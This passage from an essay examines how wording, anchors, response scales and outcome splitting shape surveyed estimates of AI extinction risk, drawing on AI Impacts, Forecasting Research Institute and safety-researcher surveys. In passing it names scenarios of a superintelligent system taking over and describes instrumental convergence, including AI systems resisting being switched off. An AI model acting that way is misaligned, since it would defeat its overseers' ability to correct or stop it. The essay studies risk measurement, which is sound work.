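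The gap was much bigger between HLMI and "full automation of labour", which the team asked a different group about. Labour counts as fully automated when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude aspects of work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

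| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should then come no later than HLMI, and possibly earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls "every task" a very high bar, which makes it even stranger that respondents expected HLMI seven decades before full automation of labour.

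*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, treats the gap as a framing effect. However, it describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions about as well as a typical human. The gap is surprising only with the wording that respondents saw. With the review's definition, it would be expected, because automating most professions is easier than automating all of them.

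Even so, the two questions differ in several ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Fear of war or economic collapse could therefore lead people to give a later date for occupations, but the fear would have to be strong. Suppose people think HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 if nothing disrupts science. To give full automation only a 50% chance by then, they would have to assign a 37.5% chance to a disruption that delays it beyond 2116, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5.

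The preceding questions also differed. Before estimating when full automation would be possible, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. The preprint adds that people may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

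The forecasts for individual jobs suggest that the word "all" is not the main cause of the 69-year gap. Respondents also expected the automation of surgeons and AI researchers to come later than HLMI, although HLMI covers every task, including surgical ones. "Every task" probably made people think of AI progress in general, while "surgeon" made them think of a person in an operating theatre. If so, most of the gap is a framing effect, but the survey changed too many things at once to prove it.

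The team also estimated the timing a third way, by asking people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started, and extending that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This suggests that the full automation estimate is the outlier, although the two similar forecasts could both be wrong.

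Some changes in wording made no detectable difference. When the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, the half of respondents who saw an additional example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models, gave practically the same answers as the other half.

### Four questions about extinction

Almost every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In one, they assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, which was assigned at random from three versions, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues with the medians in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods.

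| What people estimated | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by "future AI advances" within 100 years | 655 | not asked | 5% | 41% |

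In both years, the median estimate for a disaster caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for a disaster caused by AI advances in general. These medians look inconsistent, because the general category includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely.

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to be inconsistent to produce this result. Rounding magnified a small difference between the groups. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half the group says 10% or more. In 2023, 51% said 10% or more on the control question and 47% did on the broader one. With groups of this size, chance alone typically produces a difference of 2 or 3 points. In 2022 the groups had only 162 and 149 members, and the typical chance difference was nearly 6 points. Answers to the control question were higher both times, so the wording may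 also have a real effect, perhaps because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

For the question with a deadline, the medians are misleading in the opposite direction, because they don't show a difference. Both are 5%, but adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% from 47% to 41%. That difference is less likely to be chance, and it is in the direction logic requires, since an outcome can't be more likely within 100 years than at any time.

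The median has also hidden change over time. On the question about extremely bad impacts, it was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median did not move because neither the answers below 5% nor those of at least 10% made up half of the total. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and the remaining 20% were in between.

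A stable median can also hide large changes in individual answers. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 40 say 1%, 20 say 5% and 40 say 20%. If a new wording led the lowest 40 to say 20% and the highest 40 to say 1%, the median would still be 5%, although 80 people had changed their answers by a factor of twenty. So extreme a swap is very unlikely, but a milder reshuffling could also leave the median unchanged. The team has published its anonymised data, so anyone can compare each person's answers to the two questions they saw. The data can't show whether people would repeat their answers a month later, because nobody answered the same question twice.

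The means are less reassuring than the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the broadest extinction question and 9% for extremely bad impacts. If anything, the second figure should be higher, because the question about impacts assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the probability of disaster, and "extremely bad" seems to cover everything in the extinction question and more. Some respondents may think humanity could lose power without the result being extremely bad. Alternatively, having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have led some people to give lower numbers than the 60% or 90% they would have typed into an empty box.

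Effects like these are almost impossible to isolate without random assignment. The same study also surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard, using an adapted version of the broadest question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' 5%. But the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges instead of a blank box. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

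### What "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers

The compound phrase in three of the four questions fails the clarity test. An all-knowing judge could say whether humans were extinct, but would have to ask how much power people must lose for the loss to count as "similarly" severe. Clara, the imaginary forecaster with five outcomes, could answer 10%, or 25% if she counted a comfortable life without control as a loss as severe as extinction.

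Because the phrase covers both extinction and disempowerment, an answer gives only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. A researcher who says 5% may think extinction has a 4.9% chance or a 0.1% chance, so newspapers that report the result as a 5% chance of extinction misstate what respondents said. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the total is literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. It also warns that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

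Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction alone by 2100. This is lower than 5%, as it should be, but the estimate came from a small group and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%. A better test would randomly divide the respondents to a single survey into three groups. One would estimate the probability of extinction, another of disempowerment without extinction, and the third of the compound phrase. If people are consistent, the mean for the compound phrase should roughly equal the sum of the other two.

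### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey. He objected that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts.

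He is right that the question about impacts assumes HLMI will exist. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 30% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of being extremely bad if it does, would answer 10%. Their overall probability of such a disaster from HLMI is only 3%, so a headline that leaves out the condition more than triples it. But the assumption can't explain the survey's other results, because the three extinction questions don't include it and people gave higher probabilities in response to them.

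A broader criticism is that asking about extinction may make it seem like a serious possibility. AI Impacts replies to several versions of this criticism, though not to Dietterich by name. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest. People who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

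These replies largely address the worry that alarmed researchers were more likely to take the survey, but they are less convincing about people like Dietterich, who never started it. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why, and two of the 12 who did so said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts doubts that objectors make up as much as 10% of those who did not reply. But suppose they do, and that all of them would have answered 0%. They would then be about 8.5% of everyone invited, and if the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the true median would be at roughly the 45th percentile of the published answers. On the question about impacts, only 42% gave less than 5%, so the median would still be 5%, though by a small margin.

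A high completion rate also doesn't rule out the possibility that the question itself suggested an answer. People who had never thought about extinction by AI could finish the survey and write 5% because it seems a modest answer to a question that someone thought worth asking. AI Impacts argues that anyone who believed in a tiny chance, such as 0.0001%, and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. That is reasonable for people who already hold a belief, but less so for people who form one while answering.

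### Letting researchers name their own worries

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their concerns, which avoids suggesting an answer. Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results suggest they are not concerned about that threat. Intelligibberish gives the share who worry in its title, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

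This result measures something different from the AI Impacts survey, in which 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, so the two need not conflict. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is 90% likely to flood the internet with false information and 5% likely to end humanity. When asked what worries them, they may well write about false information. If every researcher held these views and answered this way, nobody would mention extinction, but the median probability of it would still be 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance could also name it as their main worry because so much is at stake. The share of people who mention an outcome therefore can't be converted into a probability.

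The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts also worried more about other problems than about misaligned AI when they were given a list of scenarios. In 2023, 86% said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. More than 30% said the same about each of the other ten scenarios, which included a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right". So a scenario that few people raise themselves can still worry a large minority when someone mentions it. These ratings are hard to interpret, since a person may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

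The London survey also has weaknesses. AI Impacts, a rival, notes that the survey had a 4% response rate, that the team does not seem to have tried to measure how non-respondents differed, and that it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. But these problems probably matter less than the format. To find out how much suggestion contributes to the 5% median, a survey team could ask half its respondents the open-ended question first and then ask everyone for a probability.

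### Surveys of safety researchers

People who work on AI risk give much higher numbers, though they have usually answered different questions. The post *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports 44 replies that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected in 2021 from people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the overall value of the future was to be "drastically less" than it could have been, for each of two causes. The median answer was 20% when the cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

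"Drastically less" than possible covers far more than extinction. It could include a pleasant world that never spreads beyond Earth, and Clara could put up to 45% on it without expecting most people to die. It also has no deadline. A commenter compared Bensinger's results with those of a survey taken around 2008 at a conference on global catastrophic risks, where attendees estimated only the chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100. Their answers were much lower. The commenter thought the narrower question might explain some of the difference but doubted that it explained all of it. Chance and the selection of respondents could also have contributed. People also knew that Bensinger was asking and where he worked, which could have affected the results.

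Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett received 75 replies to another survey of safety and governance researchers in the same year. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how likely various scenarios were to be responsible, including a takeover by a superintelligent system, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. These categories overlap. If two countries go to war over AI and a military system seizes power in the confusion, one respondent might count it as a war and another as a takeover, so their answers would differ even if they expected the same events. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenarios were likely, but some of that disagreement may be about how to classify such cases.

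### Alignment difficulty and unfamiliar terms

AI Impacts also asked how hard alignment is, without calling it that. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will carry out a request to the letter even when the person meant something else. In 2023, 36% called this problem harder than other problems in AI and 21% called it much harder, but respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

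These answers compare alignment with other problems in AI but don't measure how hard it is in absolute terms. If AI research as a whole became easier, alignment could be "much harder" than the rest and still take only a few years. The comparison also changes as researchers solve some of the other problems, so a respondent might change their answer from "as hard" to "harder" without learning anything about alignment.

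The summary was probably necessary. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree about existential risk, and Intelligibberish reports that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as gaining resources and not being switched off. People can understand this idea without knowing its name, but most respondents would have to guess if a survey used the term without explaining it. Explaining it would mean giving them an argument for taking the risk seriously just before asking how large the risk is.

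## Anchors, response scales and numbers heard in conversation

A number mentioned just before a question can change the answer, even if it carries no information. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number and said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower. They then estimated the exact percentage. The psychologist Scott Plous reports in *Anchoring and Adjustment* that the median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop on 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

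The anchoring index measures the strength of such an effect as the difference between the two groups' typical answers divided by the difference between their anchors. Here it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchor did.

### How strong anchoring is

Anchoring is one of the best-supported effects in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that the typical person shown a high anchor gives a higher answer than about 80% of people shown a low one. The effect remained large after the researchers adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But about 94% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies,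 so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

The effect was also found in Many Labs 1, a project in which dozens of research groups repeated well-known experiments. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026) describes the project's four anchoring tasks, in which participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day.

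Anchors can sway professionals in their own field as well as people estimating quantities they know and care little about. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study of trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average. The judges read about a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. Those who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, even though they knew that a computer science student was playing the prosecutor.

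Plous reports that estate agents also followed an anchor. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let dozens of agents tour a house in Tucson and gave them the same ten pages of information, except that the listing price varied. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. Of the two listing prices in between, the higher one produced the lower valuation, as can happen in small, noisy studies.

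In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) ran an experiment on forecasts of real events inside a phone game whose players predict things like share prices and flight times. The 549 players who took part didn't know they were in an experiment. In a question about Tesla's share price, for example, some players saw the previous Tuesday's low and others saw the same day's high. Players with a better record before the experiment were not clearly less affected by the number they saw.

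| Study | Low anchor | High anchor | Typical answers | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | 10% | 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
| Judges | 12 months | 34 months | almost 8 months apart | about 0.36 |
| Estate agents | $119,900 | $149,900 | $114,204 and $128,754 | 0.49 |
| Forecasting game | varied | varied | varied | 0.61 on average |

Estate agents and gamers may be no less rational than the people who watched the wheel, despite the higher figures. A listing price usually carries some information about a house, and every factual hint in the game was true, so it made sense to give these numbers some weight. The game also included 12 questions with invented hints, such as a share price forecast by "Sally", supposedly a member of the game's staff. These hints moved the players more than true facts did, which is harder to justify.

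The closest parallel to p(doom) is a survey about nuclear war that Plous gave to more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. Before estimating the chance of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, some people said whether it was above or below 1%, others did the same with 90% or 99%, and a third group saw no number. Compared with the third group, people gave lower estimates after seeing 1% and higher ones after seeing 90% or 99%. The effect did not seem to change with familiarity with nuclear issues, concern about war, or being asked for the chance that war would not happen. AI researchers who have thought about extinction for years may be less influenced by anchors, but the result gives no reason to assume that concern about a catastrophe reduces the effect.

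Anchoring doesn't always appear. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a study by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who tried to repeat a famous experiment in which a random number influenced how much people would pay for ordinary goods. They found very weak effects for the goods and none for lotteries. There is even less support for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people merely happen to see. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes that the evidence for them does not hold up, as did David Shanks and colleagues in 2020. A bus number noticed on the way to an interview about AI therefore probably won't affect the estimates someone gives there. Anchoring is a danger when people compare a number with the quantity they are estimating, as they do when they hear someone else's p(doom).

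Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that researchers cannot reliably measure how susceptible a given person is to anchoring. Survey designers therefore cannot reliably pick out experts who resist anchors and ask only them.

### Why numbers have this effect

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Someone who begins at 65% might move down and stop at the first percentage that seems acceptable. This doesn't explain why anchors that already seem acceptable also affect estimates, since nobody needs to adjust away from them. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also reports no evidence for the theory's claim that people adjust from an anchor in only one direction.

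Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed selective recall instead. To decide whether the chance of nuclear war is above 90%, a person thinks of reasons it might be that high, and those reasons are still in mind when they make their own estimate. This would explain why a question about the height of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate affects later estimates of its height more than of its width. However, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, found no evidence of this process in five experiments.

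A third explanation is that listeners expect a questioner to mention a number for a reason, so they infer that the truth is near it. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that this may explain the estate agents' behaviour. But it can't fully explain anchoring, because people also follow anchors they believe are random, and absurd anchors such as the suggestion that Gandhi lived to 140. Warning people about anchoring, or offering a prize for accuracy, has not reliably removed the effect.

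Researchers haven't settled which of the three explanations is right, and they have different implications for p(doom). If listeners are making an inference, following an anchor can be reasonable. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might hear that Evan Hubinger puts it above 10% and move to 5%. Hubinger studies the subject for a living, so this could be a sensible use of evidence. If the shift comes from selective recall or too little adjustment, it would be a mistake, and a number from a wheel could have caused it.

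Even when it is reasonable for people to adjust their estimates toward numbers they have heard in conversation, doing so makes surveys less informative, because people who have heard the same few numbers will tend to make the same errors. Suppose 100 researchers give estimates, and any two researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.2. Their average is only about as accurate as the average of five independent estimates, since 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8.

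### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The most dramatic example of a change in format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tournament, in which experts debated catastrophic risks with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who first gave the chance of human extinction as a percentage.

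In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample the odds of ten events, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
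| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some retellings swap the two odds. The 1 in 30 million figure must be for extinction caused by AI, which can't be likelier than extinction from any cause.

With a world population of 8 billion, the answer of a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while the answer of 1 in 30 million means about 270. Government spending that is obviously worthwhile if the first answer is right could be a waste of money if the second is.

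The result doesn't show that asking for odds lowers estimates by itself, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader blamed the format, because people usually see odds used for very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events that could easily go either way, such as elections. Another suspected that the many examples of rare events mattered more. The institute also didn't have a randomly chosen group answer in percentages twice, so we don't know how much people would have changed their answers anyway.

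Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the team removed the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest probability still on the list. Karger notes that these people could be badly miscalibrated or could be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second reading is right, they have a view about AI but no particular probability in mind, and the number they give depends on which examples the researcher lists.

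The medians may also exaggerate how much most people changed their minds. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several online surveys about extinction within 50 years. Two of them used the same wording and had more than 200 respondents each, but the median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. The means across his surveys varied only between 11% and 18%. Medians can differ this much when some people say "practically zero", others give 1% or much more, and the median falls near the boundary between the groups. In the institute's follow-up, a minority could also have kept giving high estimates while the median fell, in which case the mean would have fallen far less.

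It is unclear whether experts would react the same way. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected smaller effects because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. Suppose the new format lowered the experts' median for AI extinction by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000. The experts' median would drop from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Both groups would have changed much less than the public, and the large disagreement between them would disappear.

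### Other response scales

More ordinary scales may also affect the answers. In their 2021 survey of safety and governance researchers, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of percentages to choose from. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. In Bensinger's survey, where people typed in their own number, the median for a ruined future caused by misaligned AI was 30%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's question also covered deliberate misuse, so if anything it should have produced higher answers.

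Bensinger suggested that a list with so many low options makes low answers look normal. This is plausible, but the two surveys also reached different people. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The institute's staff gave a median of 70%. Without them and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's median was still 26%, so the institute's staff can't explain the whole gap. But he also invited people from several organisations that the other survey left out, including OpenAI and DeepMind, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the list.

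A blank answer box also works like a response scale, because people tend to enter whole numbers. In a 2018 online survey, 395 Americans typed in the percentage chance of human extinction within 100 years. About 20% answered 0%, 12% answered 1%, and only 4% gave an answer in between. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 will probably write either 0%, which treats extinction as impossible, or 1%, which is ten times too high.

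*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking for forecasts of quantities such as dates. Forecasters gave either the probability of each of several fixed ranges or quantiles, such as the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that something will have happened. Asking for quantiles was more reliable. This slightly favours the answers from the half of AI Impacts respondents who were asked for years, and who expected human-level AI sooner than the other half did, though reliable answers can still be wrong. Quantiles are also of limited use for extinction by AI, because many people think it will probably never happen and so have no 50% year to report.

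### Which format is nearer the truth?

One reason to distrust the very small numbers comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really the probability of the catastrophe assuming that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

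P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then at least one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as leading journals do. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Specialists wrote those papers carefully, whereas the survey respondents were members of the public guessing about the next 78 years of technology.

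A respondent might put the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million and be 99% sure that the reasoning behind this answer is right. Suppose they would put the chance at 1 in 1,000 if the reasoning is wrong. Their overall probability should then be 0.99 × 1/30,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 100,000, which is about 300 times their answer. To keep the total near 1 in 30 million, they would need the chance of a mistake to be far below 1 in 30,000, and hardly anybody can be that sure of an argument about AI.

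Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can raise an estimate very close to zero but can hardly lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. The reverse applies to estimates close to 100%, so someone who is 99.9% sure of doom also has a reason to be less certain.

The median for extinction from all causes looks too low on a simpler check. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. Over 78 years that adds up to roughly 1 in 13 million, which is more than the 1 in 15 million that the respondents gave for all causes combined. Some people might survive such an impact, but the median would still leave almost no probability for extinction from nuclear war, engineered plagues and AI.

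So 1 in 30 million is probably much too low, at least as a summary of what an ordinary person has reason to believe, but that doesn't make 2% right. If the imaginary respondent were only 90% sure of their reasoning, the formula would give about 1 in 10,000, which is still 200 times lower than 2%. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 1,000 for the case where the reasoning is wrong, and whoever supplies that figure might give a very different one if asked for a percentage.

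Researchers can test different ways of asking for probabilities on rare events with known frequencies, such as Karger's examples of deaths from lightning, falling fridges and bee stings, and see which gets closest to the statistics. Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment in 2024, and the first few hundred participants forecast more accurately with some methods than with others. Even if one method clearly did best, researchers would have to use it with care for AI, because people have heard of someone dying from a bee sting and can build on that, but nobody has seen an extinction.

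### Numbers heard in conversation

Most p(doom) figures come from interviews, panels and social media, where the questioner may supply the anchor. If an interviewer asks, "Hubinger says it's more than 10%. Do you agree?", the guest has to compare their own estimate with 10% before stating it, as in the wheel of fortune question. The same guest might well give a smaller number if the interviewer began with one chance in a million.

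The number that most influences an estimate may be one the interviewer never mentioned. Karger paraphrases a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction by AI. When the journalist asked whether that meant a 0% chance, she said it wasn't zero, maybe 15%. The explicit anchor was 0, but her answer was higher than many worried researchers would give. Karger thinks she was miscalibrated about low probabilities. She may also have had in mind much higher figures already circulating, which would make 15% sound optimistic.

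Published lists keep such figures in circulation. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites Ben Garfinkel at 0.4%, Katja Grace at 19% and Paul Christiano at 20%, and comments that even the low estimates are worryingly high. These figures describe different outcomes. Garfinkel's is for existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, while Grace's includes some scenarios without extinction. A newcomer who sees them together could easily conclude that a respectable answer lies between 0.4% and 20%. People who think the chance is one in a million also have less reason to publish an estimate, so they are probably missing from most lists. Lists can also introduce copying errors, as when the same page gives Christiano's figure for a ruined future as 55%, although he wrote 46%.

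If people react to these lists as the players reacted to "Sally", a number attached to a famous name could sway their estimates more than a relevant fact would. However, Yasseri and Reher did not test famous names, and their players predicted flight times and share prices, not extinction.

The wish to fit in can also change what people report, even if it doesn't change what they believe. A commenter on Bensinger's survey recalled taking part in another survey of researchers in August 2020. They gave their honest estimates but felt "a bit odd" about saying 65% where they expected many reputable people to say 10%. They had also noticed that, in a couple of conversations, they gave uncharacteristically low estimates for the arrival of transformative AI when they thought high ones would put the listener off.

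Bensinger's explanation for this is that people sound like sober scientists when they call a strange new risk unlikely but worth attention, and like crackpots when they call it likely. If he is right, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. His own anonymous survey did produce higher figures than most of those published under people's names. But another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had all given lower figures than his, so his explanation fits his own results better than theirs. Social pressure can also raise estimates, if people are reluctant to look complacent in front of a worried questioner like Bensinger.

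Rounding makes agreement look stronger than it is, because people with different vague views often choose the same round number. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the tournament's confidence intervals for the median risk of extinction were surprisingly narrow, and one suggested rounding as a cause. If a large group of forecasters write 1%, the median will barely move when a few people join or leave, even if nobody in that group could say why they chose 1% instead of 0.3%.

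A LessWrong forum post shows how hard it is to separate these influences in a single case. *Why Do AI Researchers Rate the Probability of Doom So Low?*, published by Aorou in September 2022, put the chance of doom from AI within 50 years at about 80%. A week later Aorou changed this to 20–40%, explaining that the 80% had covered every outcome Aorou really disliked, such as a world in which a few people own all the AI and everyone else has a terrible life, while the new figure covered only extinction. On this account, 40 to 60 percentage points of the original estimate came from a wide definition of doom.

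That may be the full explanation, but the post gives some reason to doubt it. Aorou had originally added that they would be surprised if more than one world in five "made it out alive", which seems to refer to surviving extinction. The post also began with the 5–10% that AI researchers had given in a survey, and a reader replied with a 10% estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord. These lower numbers could have pulled Aorou's estimate down, good arguments in the replies could have changed Aorou's mind, or Aorou could have just thought more clearly the second time.

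Cases like these suggest that anchoring and social pressure affect people's p(doom) estimates, but they don't show how large either effect is. Nobody knows what Aorou would have written without seeing the survey, or what Khan would have said if the journalist had mentioned 50%.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

To find out, a team could randomly divide 1,000 AI researchers into five groups of 200 and ask them all for the probability that AI will kill every human before 2100. One group would see no number. Two groups would watch a coin toss that determined whether they were shown 1% or 30%, and say whether their own estimate was higher or lower than that number. The other two would make the same comparison with an estimate of 1% or 30% from a real, named researcher.

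Suppose the median estimate is 3% among people who see 1% picked by a coin toss, and 12% among those who see 30% picked. The anchoring index would be (12 − 3) / (30 − 1) = 0.31, about as high as for the wheel of fortune. Since a coin toss carries no information about AI, this effect would be pure bias. If the coin-toss numbers had no effect but the named researcher's did, people would be treating the researcher's number as evidence or deferring to the name. Comparing anonymous and signed answers could then help to show how much of the effect came from a wish to fit in.

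A second experiment could separate the two changes that the Forecasting Research Institute made together. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, with one group of each kind seeing the list of rare events. The percentage group with the list would read that the lifetime chance of death by lightning is about 0.0003%, not 1 in 300,000. If its estimates fell as far as those of the odds group with the list, the examples would be responsible and the format would hardly matter. The team should also ask everyone again a month later, without any anchors or examples. Mussweiler and colleagues mention an anchoring effect that was still present after a week, but an estimate that returned to its old value within a month would at least suggest that the person had an estimate to begin with.

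## Experiments and cases on dividing an outcome into parts

The question writer's choice of which outcomes to list and how finely to divide them can shift people's answers, even when they haven't just seen a number that could anchor them. "AI causes a catastrophe" describes the same event as "AI causes a catastrophe through a war, an engineered plague, a takeover or in some other way", since the final phrase covers everything left over. A consistent person would give both the same probability, but in experiments people often give the longer description a higher one.

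### Support theory

In 1994 Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed an explanation called support theory. It assumes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), a positive number for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, the person's probability for A is

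P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose, for Farah, "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9. Her probability estimate for catastrophe is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. An interviewer then names three routes to catastrophe and adds "or in some other way". If this raises the support for catastrophe to 2, her estimate rises to 2/(2 + 9) ≈ 18%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

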